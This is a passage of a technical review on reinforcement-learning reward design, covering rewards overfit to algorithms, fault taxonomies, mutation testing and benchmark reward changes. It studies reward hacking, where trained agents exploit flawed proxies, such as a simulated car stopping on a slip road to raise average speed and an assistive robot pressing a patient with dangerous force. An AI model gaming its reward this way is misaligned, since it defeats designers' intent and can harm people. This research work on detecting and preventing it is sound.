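In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of trained agents on whether they had completed the task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on a set of simple robot-arm tasks. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Some of what matters in those tasks is hard to see on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons,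 enough to cause severe pain.

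## Experiments that change the reward and keep the task

Hungry Thirsty has an exact task metric, the number of steps on which the agent is fed, so researchers can train agents on many rewards and score them all on the same metric. Because the task stays fixed, a difference in scores must come from the reward, the learning method or chance. This approach requires knowing the true metric in advance, and designers of real systems often don't.

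### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better over the whole range of contexts D. If M(r, D) is the average task metric that agents reach after training on r in D, then

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

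Suppose one reward keeps agents fed for 50 steps with the algorithm PPO and for 20 on average across all algorithms, while another keeps them fed for 40 steps with PPO and 35 on average. The first is overfit to PPO. Among thousands of alternatives, there will nearly always be one that does worse with PPO but better on average, so finding a case of overfitting means little. Measuring how well the rankings of rewards agree between contexts is more informative.

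The team gave each of the four numbers in a Hungry Thirsty reward function one of nine values from −1 to 1. They discarded reward functions that gave being hungry but not thirsty at least as high a value as both fed states, because an agent could then simply stand at the water. This left 5,196 reward functions. The rule as the paper describes it leaves 3,996, so the actual filter was evidently looser. For each reward function, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state. They repeated this with three discount factors and two learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each new experience moves the values in the table.

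Training a neural network with PPO, A2C or DDQN takes minutes per agent, so the team compared these algorithms and Q-learning on only 107 rewards. The experts wrote all 107 during their observed sessions, and each is valid at least when food and water are in adjacent corners.

The table shows how well the rankings agree, measured by Kendall's tau-b, which the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based on. A value of 0 means no relation between the rankings.

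| Contexts compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
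| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.07 means that the same reward is better in both contexts for about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards, compared with 50 by chance. Even for PPO and A2C, which are closely related, the figure is only 62 or 63.

One of the largest reversals involves the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1]. Over 1,000 runs, agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 with 0.99. The likely reason is that the higher discount factor requires the agent to learn values much further from zero. A reward of −1 at every step adds up to about −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 for 0.8 and −100 for 0.99. If the estimates in the agent's table start near zero, it may spend most of its training lowering them.

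Changing the discount factor can change the task, so it is not a clean test of overfitting. On the larger grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. With γ = 0.5, a meal that far away counts for 1/65,536 of its value, so almost any positive reward for standing at the water outweighs it. The learning rate affects only how the agent learns, and the correlation across learning rates is still just 0.11.

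Chance also lowers these correlations. If many rewards perform about equally well in one context, their order there is mostly luck. Training agents twice on the same rewards in the same context would show how much luck matters, but the published comparison doesn't include this baseline. For example, in the first ten runs, agents trained on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] stayed fed for 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were 28 and 3, a smaller but still large gap. The true agreement between algorithms is therefore probably higher than in the table, but it would have to be much higher before rewards tuned on one algorithm could be safely used with another.

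### Comparing algorithms on a tuned reward

The correlations support Knox and colleagues' prediction that tuning a reward on one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage. Because the correlation between PPO and DDQN is −0.04, PPO's best reward is about as good for DDQN as one drawn at random from the list. The problem also affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helped. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, removing the component may lower the score even if it is useless.

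Jaeger and colleagues' driving experiment is a larger example. Whether Roach's reward or CaRL's performed better depended on the batch size, so testing only one batch size could have made either one look better.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable aid to learning. Castro advises researchers to separate the training problem from the evaluation problem and to compare algorithms only on the latter. This removes the bias from the scoring, but an algorithm that trained on a rival's reward is still at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would also give each algorithm the same budget for tuning its own training reward. When testing the rewards themselves, researchers can average over many learners. Muslimani and colleagues did this in their first study, scoring the pairs of rewards using three algorithms with 18 combinations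 of settings each.

Of the 107 rewards, the untuned task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was best for both PPO and A2C. Of the 5,196 rewards, the best at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. Every episode has 200 steps, so the subtraction lowers all returns equally and the two rewards favour the same behaviour.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence in tasks much larger than Hungry Thirsty. The first experiments, in Lunar Lander, varied one reward weight and one algorithm setting together, with 100 values of each. The best weight for distance from the landing pad changed a lot with the settings. The best weight for tilting hardly changed and was mostly near zero, so some terms are much more prone to overfitting than others.

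A search program then tuned the reward weights, the algorithm's settings, or both, and the agents were scored on a separate objective. This was distance travelled for the walking robots Ant and Humanoid, and dirt removed for Wipe, in which a robot arm cleans a table.

| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights tuned | Settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
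| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |

For Humanoid, tuning the reward weights helped more than tuning the algorithm's settings when training with SAC, but less when training with PPO. Tuning both was best with either algorithm. For Ant, by contrast, changing the weights gained nothing because the defaults were already good enough. The search could only adjust weights within an existing formula, so the experiment doesn't show how much a missing or badly chosen term would hurt performance.

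### When agents get stronger

A tuned reward can fail because a different agent learns too little from it or because a stronger agent learns too well. Evidence for the second problem was mostly anecdotal when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set out to study it systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote a true objective for each of four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and an Atari game), along with nine faulty substitutes, or proxies, in all. They then trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true objectives.

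To make the agents stronger, the team enlarged their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally received more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as network size increased. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly at a certain size.

The clearest case is a car joining a motorway. The true objective includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewards high average speed. With small networks, the car merges and slows the traffic slightly. With larger ones, it stops on the slip road and its passengers never arrive. This raises the average speed because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumber it and no longer have to brake. A designer who watched only the small networks would have had no reason to change the reward. Trial and error can miss such flaws because it tests a reward only against the agents available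 at the time.

As networks grew, true reward fell more often with proxies that measured the wrong thing than with proxies that had wrong weights. It fell with one of the four proxies that kept the right terms but misjudged a weight, three of the four that used a different quantity for the same goal, and the one that measured traffic on only part of the road. Nine cases are too few for a firm ranking, and another of the misweighted proxies, in the Atari game, lowered true reward when agents trained for longer. Pan and colleagues also made the proxies faulty on purpose, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often published rewards fail.

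The proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation in most of the tasks, but the true reward still fell in some of these. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later based a definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy that behaves in an ordinary way, such as a model of human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations that this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop forever on a slip road, so the correlation between speed and short journeys did not cover that behaviour.

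To remedy this, they subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent visits situations that are rare under the base policy. The table gives the true reward for three of the 2022 tasks, with the best version of the penalty.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
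| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks and recovered most of the possible improvement in two. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

The insulin task also shows a weakness of this kind of experiment, which is that the researchers decide which objective is the true one. In the 2022 study, the patient's health risk was the proxy and the cost of treatment was the true objective, on the grounds that a poorer patient might prefer the cheaper plan. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped them, making health the true objective and saving money on insulin the proxy. An agent that spends more on insulin to reduce health risk therefore counts as misaligned in the first study and successful in the second.

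The true objectives are also hand-written rewards, and simple arithmetic shows that some of their weights are odd. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives the formulas. The cost objective subtracts 0.32 per unit of insulin and about 0.13 for each five-minute reading of low blood sugar, but nothing for high blood sugar unless the patient dies. It therefore favours giving as little insulin as will keep the patient alive. The pandemic objective subtracts 10 for tightening restrictions by one level when nobody is infected, and 10 times the fraction of the population that is critically ill. One premature tightening is therefore penalised as much as a day on which everyone is critically ill. The larger networks in the 2022 experiment tightened early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Whether that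 counts as a failure depends heavily on the size of the penalty for tightening early.

### Mistakes in rewards that language models write

Researchers can use a language model to generate many rewards for one task and compare their mistakes and results with those of hand-written rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, did this for small grid worlds in which an agent must find a key, open a door or cross several rooms. These environments reward only success. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards to guide the agent, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions after short test runs. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs.

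| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping can clearly do harm whoever writes it. In FourRooms, the agent did best with no extra reward and worst with the human-designed one.

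Two mistakes kept recurring in the model's first attempts. The first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, was a small reward at every step that outweighed the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each move forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Another gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key and 0.25 for opening the door, so carrying the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The second mistake was misreading the environment's interface, for example by taking the code for "turn left" to be a direction of travel. These errors disappeared when the prompt documented the interface in full.

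In DoorKey 8×8, success depended far more on the choice of reward function than on the random seed. The team trained agents on each of five model-written rewards, using the same five seeds for each, and differences between rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. In a robot hopping task, the figure was 7%. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that auditing the reward code would explain much more in DoorKey than in the hopping task.

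It is less clear why the revisions helped. The revision prompt included a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. When the revision prompt contained only the test scores and a request to do better, success in KeyCorridor fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular reward, it was 70.7%. The team then gave three models the full interface description and the list from the start. Revision raised the average in five of six comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from warning the designer about known mistakes beforehand, which would be easy to try with human designers too.

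The automatic diagnosis reported reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate was low. The robot running and hopping tasks have no success signal, so the program always recorded 0% success on them. This led to false reports of reward hacking, and the model removed useful reward terms in response. All the agents in the study trained with PPO, and the overfitting experiments give good reason to doubt that the rewards would rank the same way with another algorithm.

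### Detailed instructions and whole outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a fuller description of the objective helps a model write a better reward. They used the 2022 traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, with two objectives for each. They gave Gemini 3 either no description of the objective, a description that a careful person might produce, or a very detailed one that another model had written after reading the true reward's code, and asked it to write a reward. They scored each reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, comparing the reward's ranking of 500 recorded episodes with the true objective's.

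For the insulin objective centred on health, the average scores were 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. With only three runs each, these scores are indistinguishable. For the traffic objective that combines speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration, the realistic description scored 0.27 and the detailed one 0.17. Detail did help when the objective was as simple as a high average speed, where the scores were 0.67 with no description, 0.94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the detailed one.

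The detailed descriptions were also incomplete. The one for the insulin objective mentions a non-linear transformation and a target range but gives neither the formula nor the numbers, so a model could follow it faithfully and still write a different reward.

The team's own method, EARS, starts from the same descriptions. Two language models, one in the role of a stakeholder, exchange messages about the task until they settle on a few measurable quantities. The program then makes up pairs of whole-episode totals, such as few critical cases with a long lockdown and more cases with a short one. A model picks the better outcome in each pair based on the description, and the program fits weights to those choices. For the health objective, this raised the score from 0.27 to 0.85 with the realistic description and from 0.21 to 0.84 with the detailed one. Part of the reason may be that judging whole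 outcomes avoids the step-by-step scoring that misled the experts in Hungry Thirsty. EARS did not fix the problem for the combined traffic objective, where the score with the detailed description was 0.20.

The researchers also ran EARS with answers computed from the true objective, and the scores were between 0.71 and 0.94. Those results are less convincing, because the program that supplied the answers had been fitted to the same 500 episodes that the team used for scoring. Training in these simulators takes a lot of computation, so the researchers did not train agents on the finished rewards from either version, and nobody knows how agents would behave under them.

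## Reward faults in bug reports and fault taxonomies

In the experiments above, researchers or their participants wrote the rewards for the study. Bug reports come from developers who were trying to get a program to work. Software engineers collect these reports and sort them into fault taxonomies, which are classifications of real programming mistakes. They then build tools that search for the same mistakes, or plant copies of them in working programs to see whether tests detect them. Only one of the two main fault taxonomies for reinforcement learning covers mistakes in defining a reward, and it has a whole category for the reward function.

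### From forum posts to fault types

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, 2021) started the earlier taxonomy by searching Stack Overflow for posts tagged with reinforcement learning or one of four popular libraries, and found 2,072. They also collected problem reports from the libraries' GitHub pages.

The team then kept only the 329 posts with an accepted answer and the 432 GitHub reports marked as closed, because somebody had probably found the cause in those cases. This left 761 items to read.

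Two researchers then labelled the items with short descriptions of the fault. The others commented and proposed new labels, and the team settled disagreements in a meeting. The team excluded items that did not involve fixing a bug, bugs in the libraries themselves, cases with an unclear cause, and ordinary programming errors that could occur in any software. They found 47 bugs and included 27 faults in the taxonomy. Merging similar labels produced 11 types.

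To validate the list of fault types, the team emailed 210 experienced people, of whom 19 replied. The survey asked whether they had encountered each type, how serious it was and how hard it was to fix. At least 37% of respondents had encountered each type, and 89% had encountered the most familiar one, an agent that never explores. A survey like this can confirm that the listed faults are real, but it is much weaker at finding missing ones, because respondents could name those only in an open question at the end.

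### A taxonomy without reward design

None of the 11 types covers a reward function that rewards the wrong thing. Three types concern the environment: forgetting to advance it, missing the end of an episode, and failing to reset or close it. A program that fails to advance the environment loses track of its rewards, and one that misses the end of an episode changes the termination condition. Two other types concern exploration, four concern updates to the neural networks, and two concern the networks' output.

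Three of the 19 respondents raised problem formulation, including the reward function and evaluation metrics, in their answers to the open question. Nikanjam and colleagues set these comments aside as not directly related to program faults. That is defensible, since a program fault usually means that code does something its author did not intend, and a badly conceived reward may do exactly what its author intended. But the taxonomy includes a badly chosen exploration rate, and it is hard to see why a badly chosen reward weight should be treated differently, since both are poor values in otherwise correct code.

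A reward with the wrong values doesn't count because it is not a program fault. The rule against ordinary programming errors excludes much of what remains. Forgetting `abs` in the invented driving reward, for example, may not count because that slip is not specific to reinforcement learning.

Developers do ask about rewards on the same site. *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023) sorted 927 Stack Overflow posts by the difficulty the developer faced, whether or not it was a bug. Its categories include one for implementing rewards and another that covers conceptual questions about rewards, states and actions. In one post, a developer building an agent for the game Flappy Bird had only the screen image to work with and did not know how a reward function could detect from it whether the bird had scored or died.

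### Eight kinds of reward fault

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) present the later taxonomy in *μPRL*. They studied developers who use a ready-made learning library instead of writing the algorithm themselves. These developers often still have to write their own environments and rewards, which may be why the study found more reward faults.

| | Nikanjam and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues |
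|---|---|---|
| Sources | Stack Overflow; GitHub pages of four libraries | Three question-and-answer sites; 43 GitHub projects that use one library |
| Main filters | Accepted answer or closed report | Accepted answer, code in the post and no "how" in the title; on GitHub, a bug label or the word "fix" |
| Items read | 761 | 2,787 |
| Fault types | 11 | 48 |
| Types in a reward category | 0 | 8 |

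Thomas and colleagues assigned each item to two of five labellers and measured how well they agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.546 before the labellers discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards. The paper cites the usual advice, which is to rely on data above 0.8 and reject data below 0.667. The original labels fall below the lower threshold. The later figure is well above 0.8, but it mostly shows that the labellers agreed after settling their disagreements. Another five labellers might draw the boundaries between fault types differently.

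The table lists the eight types. The last column, which this report adds to the taxonomy, separates faults that can change the task from those that only make it harder to learn.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Can it change which behaviour is best? |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal reward function | Terms or weights serve the goal badly | Yes |
| Sparse reward | The agent receives a reward too rarely to learn from it | No |
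| Reward not defined for all behaviour | The function ignores something the agent might do | Yes |
| Terminal potential not zero | Shaping leaves a bonus behind when the episode ends | Yes |
| Missing normalisation or scaling | The rewards are too large or too small for the algorithm | Usually no |
| Unnecessary normalisation | Rescaling makes training worse | Depends on the method |
| Reward wrapper after observation normalisation | Code that adjusts the reward runs after the observations have changed scale | Yes, if it uses them |
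| Suboptimal discount factor | The agent weighs future rewards too little or too much | Yes |

The example of a suboptimal reward function is one for a four-legged robot. It has to encourage speed while penalising vibration and energy use, and developers find the weights hard to set by hand. The driving papers had the same problem.

A reward may be undefined for some behaviour because its author did not anticipate it. With the invented driving reward, the car can avoid the lane penalty by driving across a field if the simulator returns an offset of zero wherever there is no lane.

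The fault with observation normalisation comes from the order in which the code runs, and each line may be correct by itself. Normalising usually means subtracting the average value seen so far and dividing by the typical spread. Suppose a separate piece of code, called a wrapper, then calculates the lane penalty from the normalised offset. If the car has mostly driven 0.4 metres left of the centre, that position counts as zero, and the car is penalised for moving to the true centre.

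Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, though it can greatly affect training. Thomas and colleagues treat clipping as an alternative to scaling, but clipping can change the task. One clipped driving reward, for example, made hitting a branch more rewarding than steering round it.

They also count sparse rewards as a fault, although a sparse reward is often the most faithful statement of what the designer wants. The discount factor raises the same difficulty. One developer in Morovati and colleagues' collection reported a model that would not learn, and the accepted answer blamed a discount factor of 1, the value that the driving auditors in effect used for their sums. (Morovati and colleagues file this case under algorithm settings, so whether it counts as a reward fault depends on the taxonomy.)

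Bug reports mostly record rewards that made training fail, while the driving audit looked for rewards that describe the wrong task. A developer whose agent learns quickly from a reward for the wrong task has no obvious reason to file a bug report.

### A robot that gains by falling downstairs

In the terminal-potential fault, which Grześ analysed, the potential used for reward shaping is not zero when the episode ends. This can make a dangerous trip look worthwhile to the agent.

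Suppose a delivery robot starts at one end of a 10-metre corridor and moves one metre per step. Reaching the far end earns 10. Falling down a stairwell at the 8-metre mark costs 30. Either event ends the episode, and a robot that waits at the start until time runs out earns 0. If p is the chance of getting past the stairwell, setting off is worthwhile when

10p − 30(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

To speed up learning, the designer adds shaping with a potential of 5 for each metre covered and no discount. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the returns become

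fall: 8 × 5 − 30 = 10

arrive: 10 × 5 + 10 = 60

wait: 0

A robot that falls every time now scores higher than one that waits, so setting off is worthwhile however small the probability of arrival, p, is. If the final potential is set to zero, the first seven steps towards the stairwell earn 35, and the last step loses 35 because the potential drops from 35 to 0. A fall then returns −30 and arrival returns 10, so setting off is again worthwhile only if p is above 0.75.

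The fix is a single condition in the code that replaces the next state's potential with 0 if the episode has ended. Without this condition, the plotted return may climb from 0 to 10 as the robot learns to walk into the stairwell, and a developer may mistake this for progress.

### Tools that search for faults

Nikanjam and colleagues used their taxonomy to build DRLinter, a tool that inspects a program without running it. DRLinter converts the program into a graph with nodes for parts such as the environment, the networks and exploration, then checks the graph against rules that each describe a pattern indicating a fault. For example, one rule detects programs that never advance their environment by matching an initialised environment with no step after it.

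The team planted faults in a working program to make 15 faulty versions, and DRLinter caught all of them. This mainly shows that the rules work as designed, since the planted faults follow the same patterns as the rules. On six real programs from Stack Overflow, DRLinter found 75% of the faults named in the accepted answers (its recall) and raised no false alarms (100% precision). The abstract seems to apply these figures to all 21 programs, but the results section gives them only for the six real ones. DRLinter handles only one family of algorithms, and its rules cover the structure of a program, not the formula for its reward. It can check that a program collects a reward from the environment, but to judge whether the reward is right, it would also need a description of what the designer wanted.

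Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built a tool that monitors training and warns of suspicious patterns, such as rewards that are still low near the end. To test it, they searched Stack Overflow for faulty programs and narrowed 426 posts down to 11 that they could reproduce. RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of the 12 faults in these programs.

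One of the two faults the tool missed was a wrongly calculated discounted reward. It has no check for this because there are many valid ways to do the calculation. It did warn that the agent's reward was still far below the maximum, so a developer would have known that something was wrong. But that warning relies on the program's own reward, so an agent that collects plenty of a badly designed reward will not trigger it. Another check, for repeated sequences of states, might still catch an agent that goes round in circles.

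### Planting reward faults on purpose

In mutation testing, engineers make small, deliberate changes to a program and check whether its tests distinguish the altered version, called a mutant, from the original. Detecting mutants is harder in reinforcement learning because two agents trained by the same program can differ by chance. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) therefore trained 20 agents for each mutant and 20 for each original. Their tool, RLMutation, can introduce 11 kinds of fault, based partly on Nikanjam and colleagues' taxonomy.

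The experiments used two tasks, Lunar Lander and balancing a pole on a cart, with three learning algorithms each. For each of two faults, the table shows the number of task and algorithm combinations, out of six, in which each comparison method detected the fault.

| Planted fault | Comparing agents in pairs | Comparing the two groups' scores | Comparing differences between and within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
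| Random noise added to every reward | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| No discounting | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

How often a reward fault goes undetected therefore depends partly on the statistical test. Still, the low counts for noise are not very alarming, because noise that averages out to zero doesn't change which behaviour is best, and an agent that learns despite it may perform well. For the same reason, noise is a poor imitation of a design mistake such as rewarding speed regardless of direction, which pushes the agent the same way at every step. None of the 11 planted faults resembles such a mistake.

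Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of mutation from their own taxonomy, including three for rewards: changing the discount factor, making the reward sparse and changing its scale. Their tool, also called μPRL, implements eight of the 15, including only one of the reward mutations, changing the discount factor. The team left out mutations that need custom work for each task. The discount factor is a single setting that the tool can change for any task, but making a reward sparse requires knowing how the environment calculates it, so someone would have to write a new version each time. The team proposed no mutations for badly chosen terms, undefined behaviour or the terminal potential.

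The discount mutation was tested on eight combinations of task and algorithm, with up to five altered values in each. Depending on the combination, 20% to 100% of these values made agents fail significantly more often. The tool counts successes and failures at the task instead of using returns, which may hide a fault in the reward function used to calculate them. A future version could therefore test altered reward functions too.

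A planned benchmark would plant faults in the reward itself. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, want to test methods that explain why an agent behaves as it does. A language model will receive a broken agent and one explanation method, and try to repair the agent. The score is

(performance after repair − broken performance) / (healthy performance − broken performance)

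limited to between 0 and 1. Six of the nine proposed faults concern the reward or the discount factor. Four of these are in a small grid where a large treasure is worth 10, a small one 1 and a pit −5. Clipping the rewards removes the difference between the treasures. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3 makes the agent short-sighted: a large treasure n steps further away than a small one is preferable only if

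10 × 0.3ⁿ > 1

which holds for one extra step but not for two. With 0.99, the large treasure would be preferable up to 229 steps further away, far more than the grid allows.

Another proposed fault cuts the large treasure's reward from 10 to 1.5 to make the agent settle for small ones. This would not work in a simple choice between one small treasure and one large one. At a discount factor of 0.99, a treasure worth 1.5 is still the better choice up to 40 steps further away, and no two squares on a 6 × 6 grid are more than 10 moves apart if nothing blocks the way. The fault would have to depend on other details, such as whether the agent can collect a treasure repeatedly. The benchmark has no results yet, and its designers acknowledge that hand-made faults may not resemble those in deployed systems.

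### Why silent reward errors rarely reach a bug tracker

A program with a faulty reward usually keeps running without an error message, and the agent still learns something. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even a broken environment can produce a beautiful learning curve if the reward accidentally reveals information about the future.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often learning curves reveal faults in the data passed between a simulated environment and the program that trains the agent. In four robot and control tasks, they altered rewards, observations, actions and episode endings, changing anything from a single value to every value. Unless every value was wrong, a check for sufficient improvement in the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten. A comparison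 with ten healthy runs caught at most 21%.

One of the reward faults gave the agent the previous step's reward instead of the current one. On a pendulum swing-up task, both checks missed this fault in all three runs, even when it affected every step. Another fault replaced all rewards with zero, so the log showed a return of 0. That is the best possible score on this task, where rewards are never positive, but the agents' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. The check for improvement caught this fault because the return never changed.

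Most of the faults did little damage to the agents. Of the 728 altered runs that passed both checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy ones. People have little reason to report a fault that leaves the agent working, although it can still make published returns wrong. However, these faults were mostly errors in transmission, so the results are weak evidence about reward functions that consistently favour the wrong behaviour, which a capable agent would learn to exploit.

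Gou and Lu's remedy is to record every step on both sides of the connection and compare the records. This found every planted fault in the 585 altered runs where they tried it. They note that it cannot find a mistake inside the environment. If a reward function is missing an `abs`, for example, both records contain the same wrong number.

Some silent faults do get reported. Gou and Lu list a fault in the reinforcement learning library Tianshou that dropped the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. Another, in the RLlib library, gave some agents a reward of 0 instead of the one from the environment. Many people run the same code in shared libraries like these and have an obvious place to report problems, whereas a reward function written for one research project may have only one user.

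When that user does notice odd behaviour, they usually change the reward and train again, as Booth and colleagues' survey showed. Developers see this as tuning rather than fixing a bug, so it may leave no bug report and no commit message containing the word "fix". Thomas and colleagues also limited their GitHub search to projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits, 10 forks and five contributors. Only 67 of 4,272 projects met these criteria, and code written for a single paper would often fail them.

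When developers ask for help instead, their posts can be removed by the other filters. Of the 2,072 posts that Nikanjam and colleagues found, 84% had no accepted answer. They examined a sample of these and put 27% in a group that includes questions about applying reinforcement learning to a particular problem, which often have no definite answer. Many questions about reward design are like this. Thomas and colleagues discarded posts with "how" in the title to exclude requests for instructions, but this would also discard a post titled "How should I reward my robot for turning?" even if it contained a faulty reward function. These filters are sensible for finding confirmed bugs, but they make the number of reward faults in a taxonomy a very poor measure of how common such faults are.

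Automatic checks can reveal some silent errors before training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends a one-line check for a bug that otherwise lets a program train on no data. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the programs that grade language models' answers before using the grades as rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short test that runs an environment for 100 steps and checks, among other things, that each reward is a decimal number. This test would catch a reward function that returns nothing, but it would miss the one that lets the robot gain 10 by falling downstairs.

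## Reward changes and errors in standard benchmarks

Standard benchmarks have many users, and their maintainers publish corrections to the reward functions. Comparing successive versions of a benchmark therefore shows which rewards needed changing and sometimes how much the change affected results. Mistakes in a reward function written for one project can easily go unnoticed, because the function may have only one user.

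In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of standard tasks with a common interface. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) guaranteed that every change to an environment would come with a higher version number, because results from before and after a change would not be comparable. For example, if the pole-balancing task Cartpole-v0 changed, its name would become Cartpole-v1, so readers of a paper could tell from the name which version the agent had faced.

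The promise covered only Gym's own tasks, not benchmarks built by other groups. Some Gym tasks also depend on separate physics software, which can change while the task keeps its name. Rewards have changed without announcement both in other groups' benchmarks and through changes to the physics software.

### Two rewards under one name in Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it at a target. Researchers mostly use it to study agents that learn many tasks at once. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) traced how its rewards had changed over time and measured how much those changes had distorted comparisons between algorithms.

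The original designers wrote one dense reward and adapted it to the other tasks. It led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, lower the gripper, close it, lift the object high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal and lower it. For simpler tasks, they removed unneeded steps. Knox and colleagues would call this shaping, since it prescribes how to do the task. According to McLean and colleagues, the adapted rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others no amount of optimisation produced a policy that succeeded often, so some of the rewards were probably invalid.

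The maintainers later overwrote these rewards with a second set. Each new reward combines several conditions, such as the gripper being close to the object. A condition has a value near 0 when it is far from satisfied and 1 when it is satisfied. If two conditions have values a and b and both must hold, the reward combines them with a formula called the Hamacher product:

ab / (a + b − ab)

When a is 1, this equals b, so a satisfied condition no longer affects the reward. The designers then multiplied the result by 10. In the pick-and-place task, the first reward starts slightly below zero and peaks at about 1,200 per step, while the second ranges from 0 to 10.

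The designers also developed the second set of rewards by trial and error. If PPO did not learn a task well enough, they added conditions to that task's reward until it did. PPO eventually reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Other algorithms also benefited, although tuning rewards on a single algorithm risks overfitting them to it.

The conference version of the original Meta-World paper reports results with the first set of rewards, and a 2021 revision reports results with the second, so even a citation of the paper does not show which set a study used.

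### How the mix-up changed a ranking

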